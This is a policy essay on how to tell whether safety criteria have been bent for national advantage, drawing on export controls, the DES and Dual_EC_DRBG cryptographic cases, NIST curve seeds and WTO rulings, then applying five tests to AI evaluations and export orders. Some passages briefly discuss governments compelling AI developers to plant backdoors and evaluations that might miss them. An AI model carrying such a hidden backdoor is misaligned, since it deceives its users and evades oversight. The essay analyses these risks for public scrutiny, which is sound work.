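Supporters of controls suspected that the government had relaxed them to please the computer industry. In a later review of the limits, the Bureau of Industry and Security did list preserving the technological lead of American computer makers as an aim, alongside national security. The two aims can be compatible, since a company that cannot sell abroad has less money for research. But wanting to help the industry also gave officials a motive to believe that controls could not work.

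In 1997 the public learned that American-made computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. GAO, the audit office of Congress, then examined the basis for the 1995 decision. The Stanford study had argued that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would become increasingly ineffective and would unreasonably burden the industry. GAO reported in 1998 that the study offered little empirical evidence that these computers could not be controlled, and that it had not assessed how countries of concern could use them for military purposes. A subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs held a hearing on the findings.

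The criticism concerns the basis of the method. If the researchers had not established what Russia or China could do with the computers, they had a reasonable estimate of only one end of the range.

The study's forecast proved more accurate. The Bureau's later review found that widely available computers had overtaken the 1995 limits. The government raised the civilian limit for Russia, China and similar countries to 12,300 MTOPS in 1999, 28,000 in 2000 and 190,000 in January 2002. The 2002 limit was 27 times the 1995 limit, which means it doubled about every 16 months for just over six years. Ordinary improvement in computers explains most of this increase.

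The growth of the market does not fully answer the auditors' point. American companies made many of the machines on sale abroad, so their exports helped to create the availability that justified further exports. Whether the limit was futile depends on what foreign buyers could have got without American suppliers. The dispute was never clearly settled. Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, still listed these computers among the export questions that Congress might take up.

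### A cipher made both weaker and stronger

Encryption provides better comparisons, because the NSA was involved in several standards and the results differed. The agency both made codes and intercepted communications, so it had reasons to strengthen a public standard and reasons to weaken it.

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed with advice from the NSA. Critics complained that the secret key was only 56 bits long, when IBM had wanted 64, and that the NSA had influenced the cipher's S-boxes, the internal tables that scramble the data. IBM would not explain how it had chosen the tables, and many people suspected that they hid a weakness.

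The suspicion that secrecy about the tables hid sabotage was wrong. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers by comparing how pairs of similar messages change during encryption. DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known about the attack in 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. They had kept this secret at the NSA's request because the technique worked against other ciphers.

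The complaint about the key was right. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so eight fewer bits made a search 256 times easier. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one for less than $250,000 in 1998 and found a key in 56 hours. It could try about 90 billion keys a second, so a complete search would have taken:

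2⁵⁶ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

With a 64-bit key, the same machine would have needed six and a half years.

The machine proved that the key was short, but it was not evidence of the motive. An internal NSA history, later declassified, records that the agency helped strengthen the tables but tried to get the key cut to 48 bits, and that 56 bits was a compromise. The agency apparently wanted a cipher that resisted clever attacks but that somebody with enough computers could still break.

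### The 40-bit export limit

The motive for the limit on exported encryption was evident. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export ordinary software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits, so Netscape offered a 128-bit version of its web browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to foreigners. A machine as fast as one code-breaking computer built in 1998 could try all of the about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys in 12 seconds.

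Foreign banks faced the same criminals as American ones, so the danger to users could not justify giving the foreign version a key that was 88 bits shorter. The government wanted the shorter key so that it could still read foreign messages, and it said so openly.

In 1995 a French student used borrowed computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days. The United States dropped most of its restrictions on encryption exports in 2000. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites, including American ones, into using the weak keys that a related export rule had required.

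### A random number generator with a trapdoor

Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had pushed for. The generator was slow, and its output was slightly less random than it should have been.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of equation whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. At each step it holds a secret number, s. It uses sQ to produce its output and sP to produce the next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then:

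d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

That person can take the output, recover sQ by trying possible values for the few missing bits, and multiply it by d to get the next secret number. They can then predict every later "random" number. It is practically impossible for anyone else to calculate d from P and Q.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. They showed that the designer could have had a backdoor, but not that the designer had kept d. Choosing the points in a publicly checkable way would have removed the doubt, but the standard did not explain how its recommended points were chosen.

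In September 2013 The New York Times reported, citing files leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had deliberately put a weakness into the standard. That month NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in 2014 it dropped the generator from its recommendations. Reuters also reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of RSA's products, though RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

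### The curves that turned out to be innocent

After the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, people re-examined another set of unexplained numbers from the NSA. In 2000 NIST had published elliptic curves for digital signatures, which software uses to check who sent a message. Each curve came from a "seed", an arbitrary number that a standard procedure scrambled into part of the curve's equation. The scrambling was supposed to prevent anyone from designing a curve with a particular weakness. But if the NSA knew of a weakness that affected, say, one curve in a billion, it could have tried different seeds until one produced a weak curve.

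The agency had never explained where the seeds came from. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts a story that the NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas made them from a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and forgot the exact words. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a prize for finding the source. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds*, relayed the view that finding it would severely weaken the theory that the seeds were chosen maliciously. This prediction is useful because people made it before they knew the answer.

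The joke turned out to be a false memory. In October 2026 a Claude model traced the seeds to drand48, an ordinary random number generator that programmers had long used. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that someone had started the generator with a computer's clock time in 1997 and 1998, taken 20 bytes at a time, and rejected seeds that gave unsuitable curves. Valsorda got the same seeds with a separate program.

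This makes a backdoor much less plausible because it leaves little room for choice. Those two years contain about 63 million seconds, so somebody searching for a weak curve would have had about 63 million starting times. A free choice of 20-byte seeds would have offered:

2¹⁶⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁴⁸

The procedure produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good reason why some are missing. But skipping about half of the seeds gives very little room to search for a rare flaw.

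Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the earlier suspicion of the curves was reasonable because the NSA had put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. The agency could have prevented 26 years of doubt by recording how it generated the curves' seeds.

### Which evidence told the cases apart

| Disputed criterion | What decided it | Time taken | Was the suspicion right? |
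|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test yields | Waves that needed no correction, and the same method applied to American tests | About 14 years | No, apart from possible small excesses |
| Supercomputer limits | The market overtook them, but auditors found gaps in the original case | 3 to 7 years | Unclear |
| DES tables | Outsiders rediscovered a secret attack | 17 years | No |
| DES key length | A working machine, then an internal history | 21 years for the machine | Yes |
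| 40-bit export limit | The rule itself | None | Yes, and the aim was open |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | A mathematical demonstration, then leaked documents | 6 years from the public warning | Yes |
| Elliptic-curve seeds | A program that reproduces them | 26 years | Almost certainly not |

Neither motive nor secrecy distinguished the good standards from the bad one. The NSA had the same reason to weaken all of them, and it was as silent about the DES tables, which were sound, as about the Dual_EC_DRBG points. A critic who relied on motive and secrecy would have been right to condemn Dual_EC_DRBG but wrong to condemn the DES tables and the elliptic curves.

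Evidence was far more reliable when outsiders could reproduce it. Anyone can rerun Valsorda's program, and any seismologist could compare the two kinds of wave. Such evidence helped even more when the same check could have supported the other side. If the method that put Soviet tests above 150 kilotons had put all American tests below it, the charge of cheating would have looked much stronger.

Technical evidence was better at showing what a criterion did than why somebody chose it. Cryptographers could prove that Dual_EC_DRBG allowed a backdoor, and engineers could break a 56-bit key, but it took documents to show what the NSA had wanted. But a critic who had only a memo saying that the NSA had altered DES's tables might have taken it as proof of sabotage, although the alteration made the cipher stronger.

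DES also shows the risk of judging a standard as a whole, because the same agency improved one part of the cipher and weakened another at the same time.

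## Tests for telling when a safety criterion has been bent

To judge whether a safety criterion has been bent, an outsider has to estimate what its drafters would have written if they had cared only about reducing harm. Trade economists face the same problem with product standards when a government says a rule protects the public and foreign firms say it protects their domestic competitors. The economists' solution is to ask whether the government would still choose the same rule if all the firms were domestic.

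### If all the firms were domestic

In *Protección y estándares* (1996), Fischer and Serra studied a market with one domestic and one foreign firm. They proposed calling a minimum quality standard protectionist if it is higher than the one the country would set if both firms were domestic. They used the same definition in *Standards and Protection* (1998, published in a journal in 2000).

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to impose a testing rule on two classes of AI models, one made abroad and one made at home. Developers would bear the cost of the rule. The figures are invented, and harm and cost are in the same units.

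| Class of models | Harm averted | Cost | Regulator blind to nationality | Regulator that ignores foreign costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 40 | 60 | 40 − 60 = −20, so not covered | 40 − 0 = 40, so covered |
| Domestic | 50 | 60 | 50 − 60 = −10, so not covered | 50 − 60 = −10, so not covered |

The nationality-blind regulator covers neither class, because the rule costs more than the harm it prevents. The other regulator covers only the foreign class, although covering the domestic one would prevent more harm. It would still do so if it counted a share w of foreign costs, as long as 40 > 60w, which means w is below two-thirds.

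This regulator answers to its own citizens, as most regulators do, and has no hostility toward foreigners. Fischer and Serra found that when a product harms third parties, a planner who considers only its own country's welfare is always protectionist in their sense. A criterion can therefore fail the test even if nobody meant to disadvantage a rival.

A regulator that wants to hurt a rival may cover foreign models even when an indifferent regulator would not. Suppose that covering them also costs domestic users 50, because they lose a cheap product. An indifferent regulator leaves the models alone, since 40 − 50 = −10. A regulator that counts half of the foreign developers' loss of 60 as a national gain covers them, since 40 − 50 + 30 = 20. It is willing to make its own citizens worse off in order to hurt the rival, which ordinary models of protectionism do not assume.

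In Fischer and Serra's model, the domestic firm lobbies either for no standard or for the lowest standard that drives the foreign firm out, since anything stricter would only raise its own costs. This suggests that a threshold just strict enough to catch a foreign competitor is more suspicious than one that is very strict for everybody.

Neglecting foreign firms can also make a standard too lax. Marette and Beghin (2007), in *Are Standards Always Protectionist?*, model many competing producers whose safety costs differ by country. Say a standard adds c to the cost of each domestic unit and γc to the cost of each foreign one. In their model the market price then rises by (c + γc) ÷ 3. Foreign producers gain if that exceeds their own extra cost:

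(1 + γ) ÷ 3 > γ, so γ < 1/2

As long as nobody leaves the market, a stricter standard raises the profits of foreign producers who can meet it for less than half the domestic cost. A regulator who ignores those profits chooses a weaker standard than one who counts them. If American developers could add a safeguard for a third of what it costs European developers, a European regulator who considered only European interests might require too little safety.

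### What trade judges look for

Judges can't observe how a safety rule would have been applied if the firms had come from other countries, so they look for signs that it was bent. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled on a Canadian complaint about Australia's ban on fresh, chilled and frozen salmon. Australia said imported salmon could bring in fish diseases, but it allowed imports of live ornamental fish and herring for use as bait, which the evidence suggested were at least as risky.

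The Appellate Body accepted three "warning signals" of a disguised restriction on trade:

- Australia had no good reason for treating similar risks differently.
- The difference was large, since it banned one product and tolerated the others.
- It had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment.

The judges called a missing or inadequate risk assessment a "strong indication" that a measure is not really about health. They also considered Australia's failure to explain why a 1995 draft report recommended admitting the salmon under certain conditions, but the final report a year later recommended keeping the ban. It was also doubtful whether Australia controlled the movement of salmon inside the country as strictly as it controlled imports, though the judges gave this little weight. They based their conclusion on all these signs together.

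They rejected one other factor, discrimination between salmon and the other fish, because it only repeated the first warning signal. Critics of AI evaluations can easily double-count in the same way. If an institute chooses a test on which a foreign model is weak, the choice of test, the low score and the longer estimated lag count as one piece of evidence.

The salmon case arose under an agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers product rules more generally, the test is whether a rule is even-handed. A 2009 American law banned clove cigarettes, along with other flavoured ones, but exempted menthol. Nearly all the cigarettes Indonesia sold to the United States were clove. The law did not mention Indonesia, but the WTO Appellate Body looked past its wording to its "design, architecture, revealing structure, operation,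 and application". A rule may put imports at a disadvantage if the disadvantage comes entirely from a legitimate distinction between products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act's Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO*, the judges found no such distinction here, because menthol also gives cigarettes a flavour that appeals to young people, which was the reason for banning cloves.

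The two governments also argued about which products to compare. The United States wanted to compare all similar imported cigarettes with all similar domestic ones, including the domestic flavours that the law had banned. The judges compared Indonesia's cigarettes with the domestic products that competed closely with them. For DeepSeek, the equivalent comparison would be with American models that the same customers might choose, both open-weight models such as gpt-oss and closed ones.

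The agreement also forbids rules that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, taking into account the risks of failing to achieve it. Under the salmon ruling, an alternative rule counts as better only if it is feasible, gives the protection the country has chosen, and restricts trade significantly less.

Countries may choose their own level of caution, and the judges refused to choose it for Australia. But Australia had said it wanted very low risk, not zero risk, and a complete ban aims at zero. A government that accepts a small risk from domestic AI models would have similar trouble arguing that foreign ones must pose none.

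### The security exception

These tests have less force when a government invokes national security. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, provided it concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or comes during a war or "other emergency in international relations". The agreement on technical barriers also lists national security as a legitimate aim.

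The United States has long argued that only the country invoking the WTO's security exception can judge whether it applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 one panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed, and in 2022 another rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed, but nobody was available to hear the case. The Appellate Body had issued no reports since 2020 because the United States was blocking the appointment of new members, according to Third World Network.

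Governments can connect almost any powerful AI model to military use, so AI rules are especially likely to fall under trade law's security exception. Trade law is therefore more useful as a method for outside critics to test a safety criterion than as a way to overturn one.

### Five working tests

An outsider can apply five tests without access to anyone's private motives:

1. *Symmetry of application.* Would a domestic model with the same test result, and the same underlying risk, face the same consequences?
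2. *Response to hazard or to rivals.* Does the criterion change when evidence about harm changes, or when a competitor catches up?
3. *A less restrictive alternative.* Could a gentler rule provide the protection the government says it wants?
4. *Tests fixed in advance and reproducible.* Did the evaluators choose the tests before seeing the results, and can outsiders repeat them?
5. *Willingness to publish unwelcome results.* Does the agency release findings that embarrass its own side or flatter a rival?

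The symmetry test is harder to apply when the danger comes from a foreign government. If Beijing can order a company to plant a backdoor, imagining that the company is American also removes the danger. The fair comparison is with an American company that some other government could secretly compel in the same way.

Choosing tests in advance matters because an evaluator with many results to pick from can support almost any conclusion. Suppose a domestic model and a foreign model are equally good, so each wins any given benchmark half the time. If the evaluator picks three benchmarks beforehand, the foreign model has a 1 in 8 chance of losing all three. If the evaluator runs ten benchmarks first, there is about a 95% chance that the foreign model loses at least three, and the evaluator can then report only three of those losses. Choosing in advance still leaves some room for bias, since the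 evaluator may already know where the foreign model is weak.

Results can be hard to reproduce even when evaluators act in good faith. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". Poor documentation of a test is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

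Publishing an unwelcome result is evidence that an agency is impartial, because a biased agency would usually withhold it. Suppose an impartial agency publishes 90% of its unwelcome findings and a biased one publishes 20%. Each such publication multiplies the odds that the agency is impartial by 4.5, so someone who initially thought impartiality was 50% likely should raise that to about 82% after the first. A welcome finding provides almost no evidence about impartiality, since both agencies would publish it.

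### Applying the tests

"Missing" means that the public record contains too little to judge.

| Criterion | Symmetrical? | Follows the hazard? | No gentler alternative? | Fixed in advance and reproducible? | Unwelcome results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU's 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, one number for everyone | Missing: the 2023 drafts | Mostly: developers can contest the label | Yes, within a 30% margin | Missing |
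| US diffusion rule | No, it sorted countries into groups | Partly: it also followed the best open-weight model | Doubtful | Partly: a public number, but loosely defined benchmarks | Partly: it admitted that weaker models were worrying |
| CAISI's V4 Pro report | Yes in the testing, no in the choice of company | Partly: the main figure measures a race | Not applicable | Mostly: two of nine benchmarks are not public | Yes: V4 Pro was cheaper to use |
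| "CCP narratives" test | No, it covers one government's talking points | Partly: propaganda is a risk from any state | Not applicable | Partly: the 2025 summary omits the rates | Partly: Kimi K2 Thinking showed little slant in English |
| China's content tests | Across companies, yes; across political views, no | Partly: not on political questions | No, for political questions | Partly: the requirements are public | Missing |
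| Fable order | No, it named one company | Probably: it followed a reported jailbreak | Doubtful | No | Missing |

The EU threshold does best on these tests, although it falls mainly on American companies because they train the largest models. In a similar dispute, cited in the clove ruling, the Dominican Republic required cigarette sellers to post a bond. The importer of Honduran cigarettes paid more per cigarette than two domestic producers, but only because it sold fewer, and the trade judges did not treat this as discrimination. The comparison is imperfect because the EU chose size as its measure.

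The diffusion rule openly fails the symmetry test, so "disguised" is the wrong word for it. Its parts are also easier to judge separately, because the safety argument for its 10²⁶ limit does not explain its list of favoured countries.

CAISI's V4 Pro report is better than the centre's overall publishing record, and an outsider could repeat much of the work. CAISI described its token budgets and settings, and warned that its scores on one public software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It also promised a fuller account of its method and of PortBench, its secret software test.

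The centre's choice of what to publish is more worrying. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed reports in June that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. NIST has since listed work on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all Chinese models. Either the halt was temporary, or it did not cover reports on Chinese models.

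The centre's predecessor and UK AISI published joint pre-release tests of American models. CAISI has not published a comparable report on an American model, so outsiders can't tell whether it would release one that embarrassed an American company. Its leadership has also been unstable. ABC News reported that the government hired and fired a director within days in April, and that the next one resigned after a few months. Directors in such an unstable post have reason to be careful about unwelcome findings, even if nobody tells them what to write.

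The "CCP narratives" test would be easy to fix. CAISI could keep its questions about China, add questions on which the US, French or Indian government has an official position, and report how often each model repeats each government's position. If Chinese models still did much worse, the finding would be more convincing.

China's content tests are a poor example of a bent safety criterion for a different reason. They do distort a safety criterion, but political control explains them better than competition with the United States does. The burden falls mostly on Chinese companies, which have to spend money on filters and political training. A government that wanted only to help its AI industry compete would not impose that cost.

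### The Fable order

The Fable order does worst on procedure. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence without setting a rule for the rest of the industry. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog says the letter was secret and came without warning, and that Bloomberg published it four days later. The essay adds that it is legally unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

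Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). A review might have caught problems such as the order's effect on Anthropic's foreign staff. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) had warned the department in a letter that an action against a single model raised important questions for the whole industry.

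There is some evidence that a less restrictive rule would have worked. Two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that this covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. By Lutnick's account, this much looser arrangement was safe enough. But it may not have been feasible on 12 June, because the department and the company may have needed those two weeks to set up the safeguards.

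When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited the Bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Diversion means a controlled product reaching people who are not supposed to have it. The wording suggests the department was responding to a hazard, but outsiders can't confirm that without seeing the evaluation. National advantage is a weak explanation in any case, since the order took an American company's best models off the market and gave its foreign rivals a chance to win its customers.

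### Honest criteria that look bent, and the reverse

Mixed motives do not make a criterion invalid. If the foreign models in the worked example would do harm worth 70 instead of 40, the nationality-blind regulator would cover them, because 70 exceeds the cost of 60. A minister who boasts that the rule will also help beat a rival has a second, perhaps bad, motive, but the rule would be the same without it. If the harm is only 40, the nationality-blind regulator would not cover the models, and the minister's second motive might explain the whole rule.

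This is why the estimate of harm matters more than the boast. CAISI's duties include testing for dangerous capabilities and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. The November report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and its partner committee combines warnings about Chinese models with a plan to build American ones. These mixed aims are good reasons to examine their work closely, but they don't show that a particular conclusion is wrong.

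Trade lawyers disagree about how much weight to give a government's purpose. Broude and Levy (2014) see little economic difference between analysing purpose separately and analysing it together with a rule's market effects, but they favour a separate analysis because it makes the reasoning more transparent. When assessing AI criteria, it also helps to separate evidence about motives from evidence about content, so that strong evidence on one does not hide weak evidence on the other.

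Unequal treatment may also reflect unequal risk. Suppose the foreign models cause the original 40 in ordinary harm, and the chance of a hidden backdoor adds 30. A regulator who weighs everyone's costs equally would then cover the foreign class but not the domestic one. The regulator that ignores foreign costs would do the same, and the disagreement is about whether the extra 30 is real.

If the House committees are right that ordinary evaluations can miss such differences, those evaluations can't settle the question. The committees would need other evidence, such as a known case of tampering or a government order to a developer. Their report has a classified annex, which may or may not contain such evidence.

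Some secrecy is justified, since published questions can help attackers or end up in training data. An agency can still commit to a secret test in advance by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. When it later reveals the questions, or shows them to a trusted inspector, others can check that they are unchanged.

Hiding the general criteria is harder to justify than hiding the test questions, because a list of the abilities being tested and the consequences of failing would probably reveal much less to an attacker. The White House settled its framework for voluntary model testing in August, and in September it reached a deal with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for the records. The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses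 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Those documents may contain operational details as well as general criteria, so the refusal alone does not establish that the framework is biased.

A criterion can also pass all five tests and still serve a national advantage. Suppose the United States required every highly capable model to have safeguards that users could not remove. It could apply the rule equally, base it on a real hazard, find that no gentler rule would work, publish the method in advance and release every result. Closed models could comply, but most open-weight models, including American ones, could not. Since most leading closed models are American and most leading open-weight models are Chinese, the rule would greatly help American companies, but it would not be bent if the danger justified it.

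A government can favor its own companies by choosing which dangers to regulate first. If ten hazards are equally serious and it writes rules only for the three on which its companies do well, each rule may still be sound. The bias would lie in which hazards were left out, so an outsider would have to compare the hazards that have rules with those that don't.
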